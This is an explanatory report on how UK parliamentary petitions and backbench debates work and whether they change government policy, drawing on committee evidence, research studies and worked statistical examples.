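# Do backbench debates and petitions change UK government policy on emerging technologies?

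## How a petition or a backbencher's request becomes a debate

In the United Kingdom, members of the public can petition for a debate in the House of Commons, the elected chamber of Parliament, and MPs who hold no government post can ask for one on a subject they choose. A minister attends and answers for the government. MPs have used these debates to press ministers on online abuse, digital identity, facial recognition and artificial intelligence, and on subjects unrelated to technology, such as grouse shooting and baby loss. Few of the debates end in a vote and none obliges the government to act, so they may not change policy at all. The procedure sets what a minister must do and how long everyone involved waits.

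Most MPs are backbenchers, meaning that they are neither ministers nor official spokespeople for an opposition party. Until 2010 they had little say over what the Commons discussed. Sir David Natzler, a former chief clerk of the Commons, recalled that on Thursdays the government would often have a junior minister stay behind to present a piece of policy that nobody wanted to debate. He was speaking on 23 June 2026 to the Modernisation Committee, which examines the House's working practices (transcript in *Backbench Business Committee and Petitions Committee Debates*, 2026). Natzler had been clerk to the Wright Committee, a group of MPs led by the Labour backbencher Tony Wright, which proposed in 2009 that backbenchers should choose the subjects for part of the week and vote on them. The Commons created the Backbench Business Committee in 2010 to choose those subjects.

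The Wright Committee also wanted Parliament to make more of petitions, but that took longer. The coalition government of 2010 to 2015 opened a petitions website, and the Backbench Business Committee had to find time to debate the petitions with the most support. In July 2012, the Commons let the committee hold extra Monday afternoon sittings solely for e-petitions, as UK Parliament's *Power to schedule e-petition debates on Monday afternoons in Westminster Hall* (2012) records. Bob Blackman, the committee's current chair, said in evidence published as the Modernisation Committee's *Backbench Business Committee and Petitions* (2026) that the committee had thought someone else should schedule these debates. In 2015, Parliament took over the website and a new Petitions Committee took over the Monday sittings.

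### From signatures to a debate

Any British citizen or UK resident can start an e-petition on the website that Parliament and the government share. The government does not have to respond to petitions on other sites. According to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, a petition must ask for a specific action that the government or the Commons is directly responsible for. Staff will reject a petition about something an independent organisation has done, so someone with a complaint about a social media company has to ask the government to regulate it. They also reject a petition that calls for the same action as one already open, which keeps the signatures for each demand together.

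The creator first finds five supporters. Staff then check the petition against the published standards and, if it passes, open it for signature for six months. Each person may sign once. Most petitions fail the check. At the hearing in May 2026 an MP, citing the Petitions Committee's submission, put the average rejection rate at around 70 per cent. Jamie Stone, the committee's chair, explained that some petitions concern matters for the Scottish or Welsh governments, some use unacceptable language, and some creators never respond to advice on how to fix the wording. Other petitions never reach the check because they don't find five supporters. One petition, which staff rejected because it did not make clear what action it wanted, complained that the site had disallowed 43,225 petitions in 106 days. The reply, published in UK Parliament's *E Petitions are supposed to be a way to raise alarm*,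 explained that such totals include petitions that never found five supporters.

The government must reply in writing to a petition that reaches 10,000 signatures. The Petitions Committee, made up of up to 11 backbenchers in proportion to the parties' strength in the House, reads these replies and can ask for better ones. On 17 November 2026 it considered eight petitions that had passed the threshold and received a reply (Petitions Committee, 2026). It requested revised replies to two of them, one on the use of children and their likenesses to promote pornography and the other on negotiations to rejoin the European Union. It let the other six replies stand, including the one to a petition for a ban on new AI data centres. At the same meeting it accepted four revised replies, on subjects from cat rescue to mentoring for children in care. These show that departments do write again when the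 committee asks, but not that any department changed its mind, since a department can answer a petition more fully and still refuse it.

The committee considers a petition for debate once it reaches 100,000 signatures. It almost always grants the debate, unless MPs have recently debated the subject or are about to. It may also choose a petition with fewer signatures, and how often it does so depends on how busy it is. Cat Smith, who chaired the committee in the last Parliament, recalled that towards the end MPs were combining petitions to reach the threshold and fill the available slots. Stone said that in his time the committee had debated only petitions above 100,000 because it had no time for the rest.

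The debate takes place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room, on a Monday from 4.30pm, and lasts up to three hours. A member of the Petitions Committee opens it by setting out the petitioners' case, usually after meeting them. MPs from any party can then speak, and a minister responds for the government at the end. Months can pass between the government's written reply and the debate. The government replied to a petition for an independent review of council tax and stamp duty on 13 April 2026, and MPs debated it on 23 November, by which time it had more than 101,000 signatures, according to the Petitions Committee's *MPs will debate a petition relating to an independent review* (2026). The petition may have spent some of those seven months gathering signatures, but Smith said that petitions now wait so long for a slot that they have almost stopped being topical.

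MPs do not vote on what the petition asks for. The motion before them is only that the House "has considered" the petition, and agreeing to it commits nobody to anything. Under the standing orders (the Commons' own rules, published by UK Parliament), MPs also cannot settle a contested question in Westminster Hall. The chair reports the disagreement to the House, and MPs can decide the matter only if someone moves a motion in the main Chamber.

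Besides granting a debate, the Petitions Committee can question ministers and outside witnesses, hold its own inquiry, or ask another committee to take up the subject. The political scientists Cristina Leston-Bandeira and Thompson wrote in *Supplementary written evidence* (July 2026) that the committee did a much wider range of things in its early years than it does now. They suggested that it grant fewer debates, even to petitions with 100,000 signatures, and instead correspond more with departments and hold more joint evidence sessions with other committees.

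### From an MP's request to a debate

A backbencher who wants a debate applies to the Backbench Business Committee. According to *How to apply for a Backbench Business Committee debate*, in the MPs' Guide to Procedure, the applicant fills in a form with a neutral title, the length of the debate (90 minutes, three hours or six hours), the reason for holding it and the names of MPs who will speak. The applicant also chooses between a general debate, on a motion that the House has considered the subject, and a debate on a substantive motion, which states an opinion or demand that MPs can vote on. Substantive motions can be debated only in the Chamber, and applicants now seldom ask for them. The applicant submits the form by Friday afternoon and makes the case to the Committee in public the following Tuesday.

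The committee expects 15 MPs to sign a request for a debate in the Chamber, split evenly between the government and opposition sides, and eight to sign a request for Westminster Hall, four from each side. A signature is meant as a promise to attend. Blackman said that the number of speakers usually matches the number of signatories, although they are often different people, and that the committee records who signs but does not attend. As a result of the signature rule, an MP cannot bring a subject to the Chamber by this route without first finding several allies on the government benches.

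Between 2010 and 2015 the committee either gave an applicant a date for a debate or told them to try again. It now keeps a waiting list, which grows by about five applications a week. In May 2026 Blackman said that the list for the Chamber would fill every Thursday until the November recess, and that some applicants might not get a debate before Christmas. An MP who applied that month to debate a newly released AI product could have waited more than six months. MPs may then get little notice of their debate, because the committee learns only a week or so ahead that the Chamber is free. The committee steers applicants towards Westminster Hall, which is quicker and has fixed timings, but most want the Chamber and the attention that comes with it.

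In the Chamber, the MP who asked for the debate speaks first, followed by other backbenchers, the third-largest party's spokesperson, the official Opposition's spokesperson and finally the minister. UK Parliament's *Backbench Business debates* gives this order and adds that the opener may speak again at the end if time allows. There is often no time for this. Blackman said that debates that should run for three hours get two at best, because ministers' statements and urgent questions come first.

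An urgent question requires a minister to come to the Chamber the same day if the Speaker, who presides over the House, agrees that the matter is pressing. Speakers used to allow very few. In *Written evidence* to the Modernisation Committee dated June 2026, Paul Evans, a former clerk of the Backbench Business Committee, counted 51 in the Parliament of 2005 to 2010, 196 in the next and 307 in the two years from 2017 to 2019. By his figures, the rate has since settled at around one every one or two sitting days. Backbenchers also use urgent questions to get an answer from a minister much faster than through the waiting list, so some of the time these questions take from backbench debates goes to other backbenchers.

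### The ballot, the adjournment and early day motions

An MP can also get a debate by winning a ballot. The Speaker's Office holds one each week for most of the Tuesday and Wednesday slots in Westminster Hall, which run from 30 to 90 minutes. The Backbench Business Committee fills the Tuesday morning slot and some of Thursday afternoon. To enter the ballot, an MP submits only a name and a subject, without a list of supporters or a hearing. Louise Thompson told the June hearing that MPs she had interviewed try the ballot first and go to the committee only after losing several times. Both routes lead to much the same kind of debate. Natzler said that after reading a week of them in Hansard, the official record, he could not tell how MPs had obtained each one.

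Adjournment debates take up the last half hour of each day in the Chamber. One backbencher raises a subject and one minister answers. Parallel Parliament's *Adjournment Debate* explains that the Speaker picks the subject on Thursdays and a ballot decides it on other days, and that any other MP who wants to speak needs the consent of both the backbencher and the minister. Few MPs attend, and there is no vote. The minister speaks last, so the MP cannot reply to a poor answer.

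An early day motion is a short written motion with no date fixed for its debate, and the House almost never debates one. MPs sign it to show support, and campaigners count the signatures, but ministers are free to ignore them.

### What a minister has to do

| Route | How it starts | What the minister must do |
|---|---|---|
| E-petition, 10,000 signatures | Members of the public sign | Reply in writing; the Petitions Committee may ask for a better reply |
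| E-petition debate | The Petitions Committee agrees, usually after 100,000 signatures | Attend and speak |
| Backbench Business debate | An MP applies with 15 supporters (Chamber) or eight (Westminster Hall) | Attend and speak; nothing further, even if MPs pass a motion |
| Balloted debate in Westminster Hall | An MP wins the Speaker's ballot | Attend and speak |
| Adjournment debate | An MP wins a ballot or the Speaker chooses the subject | Attend and speak |
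| Early day motion | An MP tables it and others sign | Nothing |

These duties rest on House practice rather than statute. Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrats' chief whip, observed at the June hearing that nothing requires the government to act on a petition once the minister has responded, which makes the public's expectations hard to manage. Stone would like to go back to petitioners after the debate and ask what they thought of the government's answer, a step the procedure does not currently include.

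### Who controls the time

The standing orders give the Backbench Business Committee 35 days in each session, of which at least 27 must be in the Chamber. Evans traced the 27 to a rule of thumb of one day for each sitting week, excluding the weeks taken up by the Budget and the King's Speech. Evans traced the other eight to about a third of the Thursday sittings in Westminster Hall. But Natzler, who wrote the Wright Committee's report, called the figures "fairly random" and thought the negotiators of 2010 could as easily have settled on two fewer days or four more.

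A session is supposed to last about a year, but the one that began after the 2024 election lasted nearly two. No rule entitled backbenchers to a second allotment of days. The government gave them more by informal agreement, while taking some Thursdays back for its own bills. The government also decides when the days fall. When Blackman opened a hearing in December 2025, he said the Chamber debates on offer took place "on days that the Government allocate to us" (Backbench Business Committee, *Backbench Debates*, 2025). Tom Fleming, a political scientist at University College London, proposed guaranteeing four backbench days in every four sitting weeks. Evans doubted that any formula would give much protection, because a government with a majority can always pass a motion to set it aside.

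The Modernisation Committee has been examining these arrangements since 16 March 2026. Its *Backbench Business Committee and Petitions Committee Debates* describes an inquiry into the number of backbench days, how they are divided between the two rooms, how applications are handled, and whether petitions should have guaranteed time in the Chamber. Sir Alan Campbell chaired the hearings on whether backbenchers had enough time while he was also Leader of the House, the minister who manages the government's business in the Commons and allocates that time.

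Recent petition debates on special educational needs, indefinite leave to remain and digital ID drew more MPs than Westminster Hall could hold, and Stone saw some look in and leave. His committee can already apply to Blackman's for time in the Chamber but has never done so. Both chairs would prefer petitions to have a separate allowance, and Blackman insisted that it must not be taken from his committee's. Stone's committee suggested about six Chamber debates a session, while Thompson thought three or four a year would be plenty. She and Fleming opposed using a higher signature threshold to choose them, which Thompson thought would favour the best-organised campaigns.

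Thompson and Leston-Bandeira also wanted to abolish the Speaker's ballot and let the Backbench Business Committee choose among competing requests. Natzler thought putting everything under one committee sounded "a little bit Soviet". By early December 2026 the Modernisation Committee had not published a report.

Some smaller changes have gone through without it. In April 2026 Campbell moved motions for the Backbench Business Committee's chair and members to serve for a whole Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Select Committee Statements Debate*, 2026). Previously the House had to elect them every session, and no backbench debates could be scheduled until it had. The committee had asked for the change in a report marking its fifteenth anniversary. The change took effect because a minister agreed to put it to the House.

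When MPs do vote, the government's majority usually lets ministers defeat a motion they dislike. If they lose, or stay away and let it pass, the motion records the House's opinion but does not change the law. An amendment to a bill can change the law. If both Houses accept it and the bill becomes an Act, the new wording binds ministers, regulators and companies, even if the government opposed it. Backbenchers get their main chance to amend a government bill on the floor of the Commons at its report stage, when the whole House considers a text that a smaller committee has already examined. Evans considered this the part of the timetable most short of time, and wrote that he would be tempted to trade some backbench days for more of it.

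## How a debate without a vote could influence government, and how to tell

Evans was tempted to swap backbench debates for time to amend bills, which makes sense if MPs influence government only by voting. Ministers control most of the timetable and usually the votes, and only they can propose new spending. If MPs have no other influence, a debate without a vote should change nothing, because a minister who dislikes what MPs ask for in Westminster Hall can read out the existing policy and leave.

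Many writers have thought as little of Parliament as a whole. Dunleavy (2017), in *Audit 2017*, writes that the Commons was once a "byword" among political scientists for weak control of government. Russell (2015), in *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament*, quotes a popular book on government failures that described Parliament as marginal or irrelevant for much of the time and said it "might as well not exist". Flinders and Kelso (2011), in *Mind the Gap*, accepted that governments have gained power at parliaments' expense, but thought that Parliament looks much less feeble when critics judge it by realistic expectations.

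### Influence that no vote records

Meg Russell, a political scientist at University College London, and Philip Cowley wrote an article that drew on four large data sets and more than 500 interviews. They argued that sceptics of Parliament's influence look mainly at the moment of decision and count mainly government defeats, which are rare.

One of the data sets covers 12 government bills and the 4,361 amendments that ministers, MPs and peers proposed to them. Parliament agreed to 95 per cent of the government's amendments and 4 per cent of everyone else's. These figures understate the influence of MPs and peers outside government. Nearly three-quarters of the government's amendments had little policy substance, and Russell's team traced over 60 per cent of the rest to pressure from those MPs and peers. Typically an MP or peer proposed a change, the minister promised to think about it, the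 proposer withdrew it, and the minister later proposed a government version. The official record then shows a successful government amendment and no defeat.

Government MPs have also become more willing to rebel. In two sessions of the 1950s, not one of them voted against the party line. Some rebelled in 28 per cent of votes in the 2005 to 2010 Parliament, and in 35 per cent under the coalition that followed. Rebels still seldom won, but ministers sometimes backed down before the vote, as Gordon Brown did over the privatisation of Royal Mail.

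All of this evidence concerns legislation, which limits what it can show about debates. Ministers know that an MP who withdraws an amendment could have insisted on a vote, a threat that an MP speaking in Westminster Hall cannot make.

The closest case is in *Legislation at Westminster* (Russell and Gover, 2017), a study of the same 12 bills. Labour backbenchers wanted a law on corporate manslaughter, which would let courts convict companies for deaths they cause. They kept up the pressure with early day motions and private member's bills, which are introduced by MPs or peers who are not ministers and seldom pass without government help. A source close to Tony Blair told the researchers that "TB didn't want corporate manslaughter legislation, for a variety of reasons". The government legislated anyway, partly to placate its backbenchers. They could not have forced the law through with those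 tools, but they could show how much they cared, and Blair needed their votes on other things. A debate could also show how much backbenchers care about an issue. However, other causes may have contributed to the government's decision, and this account is one insider's recollection.

### From a speech to a decision

Russell and Gover describe six "faces" of parliamentary power. Amendments are the visible one, and a debate without a vote can't produce them. It could still influence government through the other five, but each depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail.

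The simplest way a debate could influence government is by setting its agenda. Once a debate is scheduled, officials must brief a minister to speak in it. If the subject is new, the department may have to form a position, and ministers may find a modest new policy easier to defend than none. The effect should be greatest for neglected subjects, because a department that settled its view years ago can reuse the old briefing. A department can also drop the subject if the press loses interest after the debate.

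A minister also has to give reasons in public. If officials drafting the speech notice that the reasons are weak, or MPs say so, the minister may offer a review rather than defend them again. But a minister can get through a debate without offering new reasons, and because the minister speaks last, MPs may have no chance to object. In petition debates between 2015 and 2017, ministers often gave new information, but some only repeated the written reply to the petition at greater length (Leston-Bandeira, 2019, *Parliamentary petitions and public engagement*).

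MPs can also expose a problem that the department has missed. After a petition against employers who make women wear high heels, the Petitions Committee held an inquiry and found that the Equality Act 2010 was not fully protecting workers from discrimination. It also found that employment tribunal fees helped deter women from bringing claims. The minister, Caroline Dinenage, called the evidence sessions "invaluable in setting out the extent of the problem" and listed what the government would do. To influence government in this way, MPs need new facts, and those facts have to reach the minister. Leston-Bandeira found that MPs used the public's evidence unevenly in debates, sometimes because there was too much of it to sort in time. In the high heels case, the committee had found the facts before the debate.

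Debates can have a stronger influence through anticipated reactions, the changes ministers make in advance because they expect trouble in Parliament. Suppose several government MPs criticise a policy in a debate. The whips, who manage the party's votes, warn ministers that these MPs may rebel when a bill on the subject arrives, and ministers soften the bill. This requires critics on the government's side who are willing to vote against it, and an upcoming vote that ministers could lose. With a large majority, ministers can ignore dozens of unhappy colleagues. Debates may matter more once the House of Lords, where the government usually lacks a majority, gets involved. Russell and Gover found that ministers often back down after a Lords defeat if their own MPs share the peers' concerns, as they did over Blair's identity cards. A debate is one way for ministers to find out whether their MPs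 share those concerns.

Russell and Gover think ministers also absorb their backbenchers' views so thoroughly that they never propose some ideas. Sometimes MPs strengthen ministers who already want to act, as when MPs of all parties backed a smoking ban that the tobacco industry opposed. A supportive debate might help a minister win an argument with the Treasury, but it changes policy only if the minister would otherwise have lost.

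Anticipated reactions are hard to test because they can explain almost any record. The Lords defeated the government less often over the decade to 2010, after an early peak. Russell thinks this "almost certainly" happened because ministers had learned what peers would accept. She may well be right, but the figures would look the same if peers had become less willing to defeat the government. The theory needs support from outside the voting record, and Russell and Gover find some in the government's own *Guide to Making Legislation*, which tells officials to plan "possible concessions and fallback positions" before a bill reaches Parliament. This evidence, too, is about bills, and a department preparing for a Monday petition debate doesn't have to concede anything to get its way.

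### What petitioners can gain without a new policy

Petitions can achieve things that have little to do with policy, which is one reason why people disagree about whether they work. Leston-Bandeira spent six months with the Petitions Committee in 2016 and 2017, observed 55 meetings and other sessions, and interviewed 17 MPs, staff and petitioners. She sorted what petitions do into four roles:

- **Linkage** connects the public with Parliament. People learn how the institution works, take part in politics, or let off steam.
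- **Campaigning** helps a cause to spread and its supporters to find each other. A petition on the state pension age did this for women born in the 1950s, whose movement grew from it.
- **Scrutiny** puts a subject on Parliament's agenda, gathers evidence about it and makes ministers answer questions.
- **Policy** covers finding gaps in a policy, suggesting improvements, adding to pressure for change, and changing it.

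The roles reinforce one another, so a campaign that grows through a petition may win years later by other means. Leston-Bandeira argued in a shorter account, *Can you make a difference when you sign an e-petition?*, that a petition's effects may take years and don't end with the debate. But a petition can succeed at linkage and campaigning without changing the government's position. The "safety-valve" part of linkage could even help ministers resist change, since people who have vented their anger may press less hard afterwards. Leston-Bandeira judged that the system mainly served linkage, followed by scrutiny, and that at least three petitions had arguably affected policy. One petitioner thought a poor debate had set the cause back.

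Catherine Bochel, in *Petitions Systems*, also rejects simply dividing petitions into successes and failures. She followed 53 petitions in the Scottish Parliament and 37 in the Welsh Assembly for a year from March 2010, and separated the actions that committees took from the outcomes that petitioners got. Nearly nine in ten actions consisted of writing to someone. More actions did not reliably bring a bigger result. The Scottish committee took nine actions on a petition about the rights of school-age workers, and the result was a plan to promote an existing leaflet and the offer of a meeting. After the committee took five actions on a petition about derelict property, the Scottish Government amended its draft guidance on compulsory purchase to meet the petitioner's points.

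Bochel places petition outcomes on a continuum from winning everything to winning nothing, with publicity, information and a hearing in between. This fairly describes what petitioners get, but it doesn't measure what they caused. One Welsh petition asked for compulsory guidance to schools on homophobic bullying. The committee told the petitioners about new guidance that the Welsh government was already due to publish, though it was unlikely to be compulsory. Bochel counts this as a partial success, but the petitioners would probably have got the same guidance without petitioning.

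### A scale of results

Judged by what government does, the results of a debate range roughly from those ministers can give most easily to those they would find hardest to reverse.

| Result | What counts | Why it may amount to less |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller explanation | The minister gives reasons or facts missing from earlier replies | The policy stays the same |
| Promised review or consultation | The government undertakes to examine the question | It may use the review to delay, or never finish it |
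| Changed position | A minister accepts something the government had refused | A successor can reverse it |
| Money | A department commits funds to the purpose | It may have announced the same funds before |
| Law | Parliament passes an Act, or ministers make regulations | The rule may be narrower than the request, or not yet in force |

A result near the bottom of the table is not necessarily better evidence that the debate mattered. The government told petitioners who wanted a tax on sugary drinks that it had no plans for one. The Chancellor later announced a levy on soft drinks companies, which has since taken effect. This is as strong a result as a petitioner can hope for, but the Petitions Committee itself said the petition had obviously not achieved it alone. A minister who reads out a new figure because an MP asked for it has done far less, but the link to the MP's request is clear.

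Meghan Benton and Russell measured the influence of select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that investigate departments, by listing 1,831 recommendations that seven committees made to central government between 1997 and 2010. They checked how the government replied to each one and, separately, what it did. By Russell's account, the government accepted 40 per cent in full or in part, and fully or substantially carried out 44 per cent of the 1,334 whose outcomes the researchers could measure. If the seven committees were typical, the government was acting on about 450 recommendations a year, of which some 200 called for a medium or large change in policy.

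Checking separately whether the government acted matters for debates too, because ministers may not keep the promises they make in them. But Benton and Russell could follow up written recommendations. A petition names an action, so a researcher can score it in a similar way, but when the motion is only that the House has "considered" a subject, speakers may have asked for many different things. The 44 per cent figure also doesn't measure influence, since committees can recommend what departments already intend to do. Officials thought that much of the committees' power came from something other than their recommendations, and one attributed it to "the fear of having to appear in front of them".

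### Why a change after a debate proves little

Popular subjects attract both petitions and ministers' attention. A frightening news story about a technology may produce 100,000 signatures and a new government policy in the same year without either causing the other. This can make a count of adopted proposals misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose MPs debate 100 of 200 proposals for new rules on technology, and a year later a researcher counts how many the government has adopted.

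| Invented example | Debated | Not debated |
|---|---|---|
| Much public attention | 32 of 80 adopted (40%) | 8 of 20 adopted (40%) |
| Little public attention | 2 of 20 adopted (10%) | 8 of 80 adopted (10%) |
| All proposals | 34 of 100 adopted (34%) | 16 of 100 adopted (16%) |

The debates made no difference to whether the government adopted a proposal. It adopted 40 per cent of the well-known proposals and 10 per cent of the obscure ones, whether or not MPs debated them. Overall, debated proposals were twice as likely to be adopted as undebated ones (bottom row), but only because most of the debated proposals were well known.

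Real comparisons are harder because a researcher can't measure everything that draws both MPs and ministers to a subject. The most serious unmeasured factor is ministers' private intentions. A minister who has already approved a policy has good reason to announce it in a debate and take credit for it, which can make the debate look like the cause.

Comparing debated proposals with undebated ones can also understate the effect of a debate. People tend to petition for things that the government is refusing to do, so debated proposals may be unusually hard to win, which could hide a real effect. Ministers may also give way early to avoid an embarrassing debate. A researcher would then count a success among the proposals that MPs never debated, even though the prospect of a debate produced it.

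### How to test a single case

With so few suitable comparisons, researchers often examine one case closely. In process tracing, they work out what evidence a proposed cause would have left behind, then look for it. The Treasury's evaluation guide, *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation*, recommends this method for single cases where no comparison is available. Its example is a study of whether a health campaign in Ghana influenced government policy.

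*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient to confirm an explanation. A hoop test checks for something necessary. For example, a debate cannot have caused a policy that the department approved before anyone proposed the debate. If the department approved the policy afterwards, the debate may have caused it, but many other explanations are also possible. A smoking gun, such as an internal memo advising the minister to change the policy because of what MPs said, is sufficient but not necessary. A straw in the wind, such as a minister thanking petitioners, is neither, because ministers do this whether or not they listened to them. Evidence that is both necessary and sufficient would be decisive, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely find any.

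The Treasury guide suggests that evaluators can put numbers on such judgements with Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the debate mattered ÷ chance of seeing it if the debate didn't)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a debate changed a policy. If a minister would thank the petitioners in 90 per cent of cases where the debate mattered and 70 per cent where it didn't, those thanks raise the chance only to 24 per cent. If a memo naming the debate as the reason would turn up in 30 per cent of cases where the debate mattered and 1 per cent where it didn't, finding one raises the chance from 20 to 88 per cent. Failing to find one lowers the chance only to 15 per cent, because departments keep most of their advice private.

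Whether a debate in Parliament influenced government can be tested by looking at timing, documents, other possible causes and similar cases where nothing changed. A petition for more research into brain tumours, which Leston-Bandeira considers the clearest example of policy change in her study, illustrates these tests.

The timing is consistent with the petition having influenced the government. The government's first reply, in September 2015, was dismissive. The Petitions Committee then held an inquiry, and when MPs debated the petition in April 2016, the minister, George Freeman, said that "the Government accepts that we need to do more in this space". He set up a working group that included a representative of the petitioners. The group reported in February 2018, and the government announced £45 million for research. The petition seems more likely to have caused the change in position,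 which came seven months after the first reply, than to have caused the funding, which came more than two years after it and left more time for other causes.

Looking for policy changes only after a debate or hearing can miss some of its influence, because ministers who are worried about the event may act before it. In a case about the meningitis B vaccine, the government published a long-delayed report the day before it was due to give evidence to the Petitions Committee. The minister confirmed that pressure from the committee had led to publication.

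The documents also suggest that the brain tumour petition had some influence. The working group acknowledged the petition's contribution to its recommendations, and in 2019 the Health Secretary said that the petition process had increased government attention to the subject. Some of this may be courtesy, but both statements describe specific effects.

Rival causes are harder to deal with. Medical charities were also campaigning, but evidence that they had influence would not rule out the petition having some too. In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier cited work by Sherry Zaks showing that competing explanations can be true together. Another possible cause, inside Parliament, is the committee's inquiry, which began when the petition had just over 10,000 signatures, far short of the usual number for a debate. If the inquiry persuaded Freeman, the debate was only the occasion for announcing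 his promise, and he might have made the same promise in a letter.

Comparing petition debates that followed a full inquiry with those that did not could help to separate the effect of the inquiry from that of the debate. The committee held only two full inquiries in that Parliament, on brain tumours and on dress codes, and ministers promised action after both. Most petition debates had no inquiry. If ministers promised action much less often after those debates, that would suggest the inquiries had more influence than the debates. Some doubt would remain, because the committee chose both subjects and may have picked ones on which it expected ministers to listen.

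## What counts of petitions and speeches show

Few petitions get as far as the one on brain tumours. Leston-Bandeira counted how many e-petitions people submitted during the 2015 to 2017 Parliament, the first to use the current website, and how many reached each stage.

| Stage | Petitions | Share of the stage before | Share of all submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 31,731 | | 100% |
| Accepted | 10,950 | 34.5% | 34.5% |
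| Reached 10,000 signatures and received a reply | 487 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Reached 100,000 signatures | 66 | 13.6% | 0.21% |
| Debated after reaching 100,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 0.16% |

MPs also debated 15 petitions with fewer than 100,000 signatures, bringing the total to 65, or about one in every 490 submitted. Most petitions fail long before the Petitions Committee has to decide anything. Of those that reached 100,000 signatures, three in four were debated.

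The figure of 31,731 leaves out most of the petitions that people began. The website gives each new petition a number, and Castel found in *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019* that 65.3 per cent of the numbers issued between 2015 and 2017 never led to a published petition. The committee told her that some were technical errors but most belonged to petitions without five supporters. If so, people started roughly 91,000 petitions in that Parliament, and the government replied to about one in 190.

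The rejection rate makes the system look harsher than it is. Castel examined 116,846 petitions from 2011 to 2019, of which staff had rejected 56 per cent. Just over half of the rejected petitions duplicated one that was already open, so their creators could sign that one instead. On 25 June 2016, two days after the referendum on leaving the European Union, staff rejected 2,330 of the 2,540 petitions published that day. Another quarter of the rejected petitions concerned matters for which neither the government nor Parliament was responsible, and 18 per cent did not ask for a clear action.

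Castel also read the government's replies. From the first reply in October 2011 until 2015, departments answered 91 per cent of eligible petitions, and they answered nearly all of them after the Petitions Committee took over. The average reply grew from 318 words to 402. But departments often wrote that the government had "no plans" to do what petitioners asked for, and sometimes pasted the same paragraph into replies to several petitions.

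Three of the petitions Leston-Bandeira discusses arguably affected policy. That is just under 5 per cent of the 65 that MPs debated, or one for every 10,600 submitted. She was describing what petitions do and did not check the outcome of every one, so three is a minimum and the 5 per cent is not a success rate.

Nobody seems to have published a full count of petitions, from submission to debate, for any Parliament since 2019, but official figures cover parts of that sequence. UK Parliament's *All petitions* lists 52,033 petitions, including rejected ones, for the Parliament of 2019 to 2024. In late July 2025, a year into the present Parliament, UK Parliament's *Petitions* showed 122 petitions with a government reply and 15 waiting for one, as well as 19 that had been debated and 12 waiting for a debate. It is unclear whether these totals included closed petitions.

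### Most petitions stall and a few take off

*Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) tracked the daily signature totals of 8,326 petitions on the Downing Street website, an earlier system that the government ran itself, from February 2009 to March 2011. A petition needed only 500 signatures for an official reply, but 94 per cent failed to get them. Of the 534 that succeeded, 230 did so on the day they opened, and only 31 took more than a month.

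The same researchers then tracked the site's successor by the hour in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013). In the 18 months to February 2013, 19,789 petitions collected 7.3 million signatures. The average was 369 per petition, but half of the petitions had just one signature. Only 0.7 per cent reached 10,000 signatures, and 0.1 per cent reached 100,000.

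They described the growth of a petition with a simple formula:

signatures an hour from now = signatures now × (1 + appeal of the petition × outreach of the site)

Each petition has its own constant appeal. Outreach is the same for every petition of a given age and shrinks as the petition gets older. A petition with 1,000 signatures gains 100 in the next hour when appeal times outreach is 0.1, but only one when that product has dropped to 0.001. Yasseri and colleagues estimated that outreach falls to 0.1 per cent within ten hours, and concluded that a petition's fate is virtually settled after a day. About half of the site's visitors came from Facebook or Twitter, where people see a link only if a friend posts it. On average, a petition needed 3,000 signatures in its first ten hours to have 100,000 after three months.

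Some of the biggest recent petitions grew quite differently. Of the five largest petitions of the present Parliament, two reached 10,000 signatures within about three days of opening, but the others took six, eight and twelve weeks, according to data UK Parliament published in August 2026. The slowest, which called for the repeal of the Online Safety Act, took 84 days to collect its first 10,000 signatures and only ten more days to reach 100,000. The formula describes an average across thousands of petitions that hardly anyone signed. A petition can grow slowly for weeks and then quickly, presumably when its subject gets into the news, but five petitions chosen for their size can't show how often this happens.

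Signatures are spread just as unevenly on the present site. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (Vidgen and Yasseri, 2019) analysed the 10,950 petitions accepted between 2015 and 2017. Sixty-four per cent had fewer than 100 signatures, while the ten most-signed petitions had 30 per cent of the total. The study used software to sort the petitions into ten broad subjects, from driving to healthcare, and found that the chance of reaching 10,000 signatures ranged only from 3.1 to 5.6 per cent across subjects. So a petition's broad subject seems to matter less than whether people hear about the petition.

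That makes it harder to tell what a debate achieves. Helen Jones, the Petitions Committee's first chair, recalled in the Hansard Society podcast *Do petitions work?* (2025) that the committee had not been sure the brain tumour petition would reach 100,000 signatures. She attributed its success to the charities involved. Charities that can gather 100,000 signatures can also brief journalists and write to ministers, and would probably do so whether or not MPs held a debate.

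The growth studies do not measure influence on policy, and Hale and colleagues noted that their data covered only what petitioners did. They also mentioned one case from outside the data, in which policymakers admitted off the record that a Downing Street petition against charging drivers by the mile had helped to get the policy scrapped. The source is anonymous, but officials had little reason to claim falsely that they had backed down.

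### Signatures and speeches

The website also shows how many people have signed in each constituency, and MPs check these figures. Jamie Stone told the Hansard Society that an MP who sees 2,000 local signatures may decide to attend the debate to avoid annoying those constituents. He thought this was one reason MPs had been filling Westminster Hall.

Researchers can use these local figures to test whether signatures affect what MPs do. Some MPs speak in almost every debate, so researchers need to compare how often the same MP speaks on subjects that many constituents signed petitions about and on subjects that few did. Comparing MPs on the same petition also removes the effect of national publicity, which reaches all of them.

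The local pattern that remains can still mislead. If a hospital is about to close, people nearby will sign a petition and their MP will speak about the closure, but the MP would have spoken without the petition. An MP who cares about a subject may also have urged constituents to sign. This is a real risk, because Vidgen and Yasseri found that some subjects drew support from all over the country and others from particular places. It would help to check whether the signatures came before the MP took an interest.

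Suppose the test shows that an extra thousand signatures in a constituency make its MP more likely to speak. The petition has then increased participation in the debate, though some of those MPs will have come to oppose it. The minister may give 40 speakers the same answer as four, in which case the number of speeches would rise tenfold with no change in policy. More speeches could still affect policy indirectly, by warning the whips of a rebellion on a later bill, but a researcher would have to follow the subject from the debate to the bill to show that.

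### Which petitions got what they asked for

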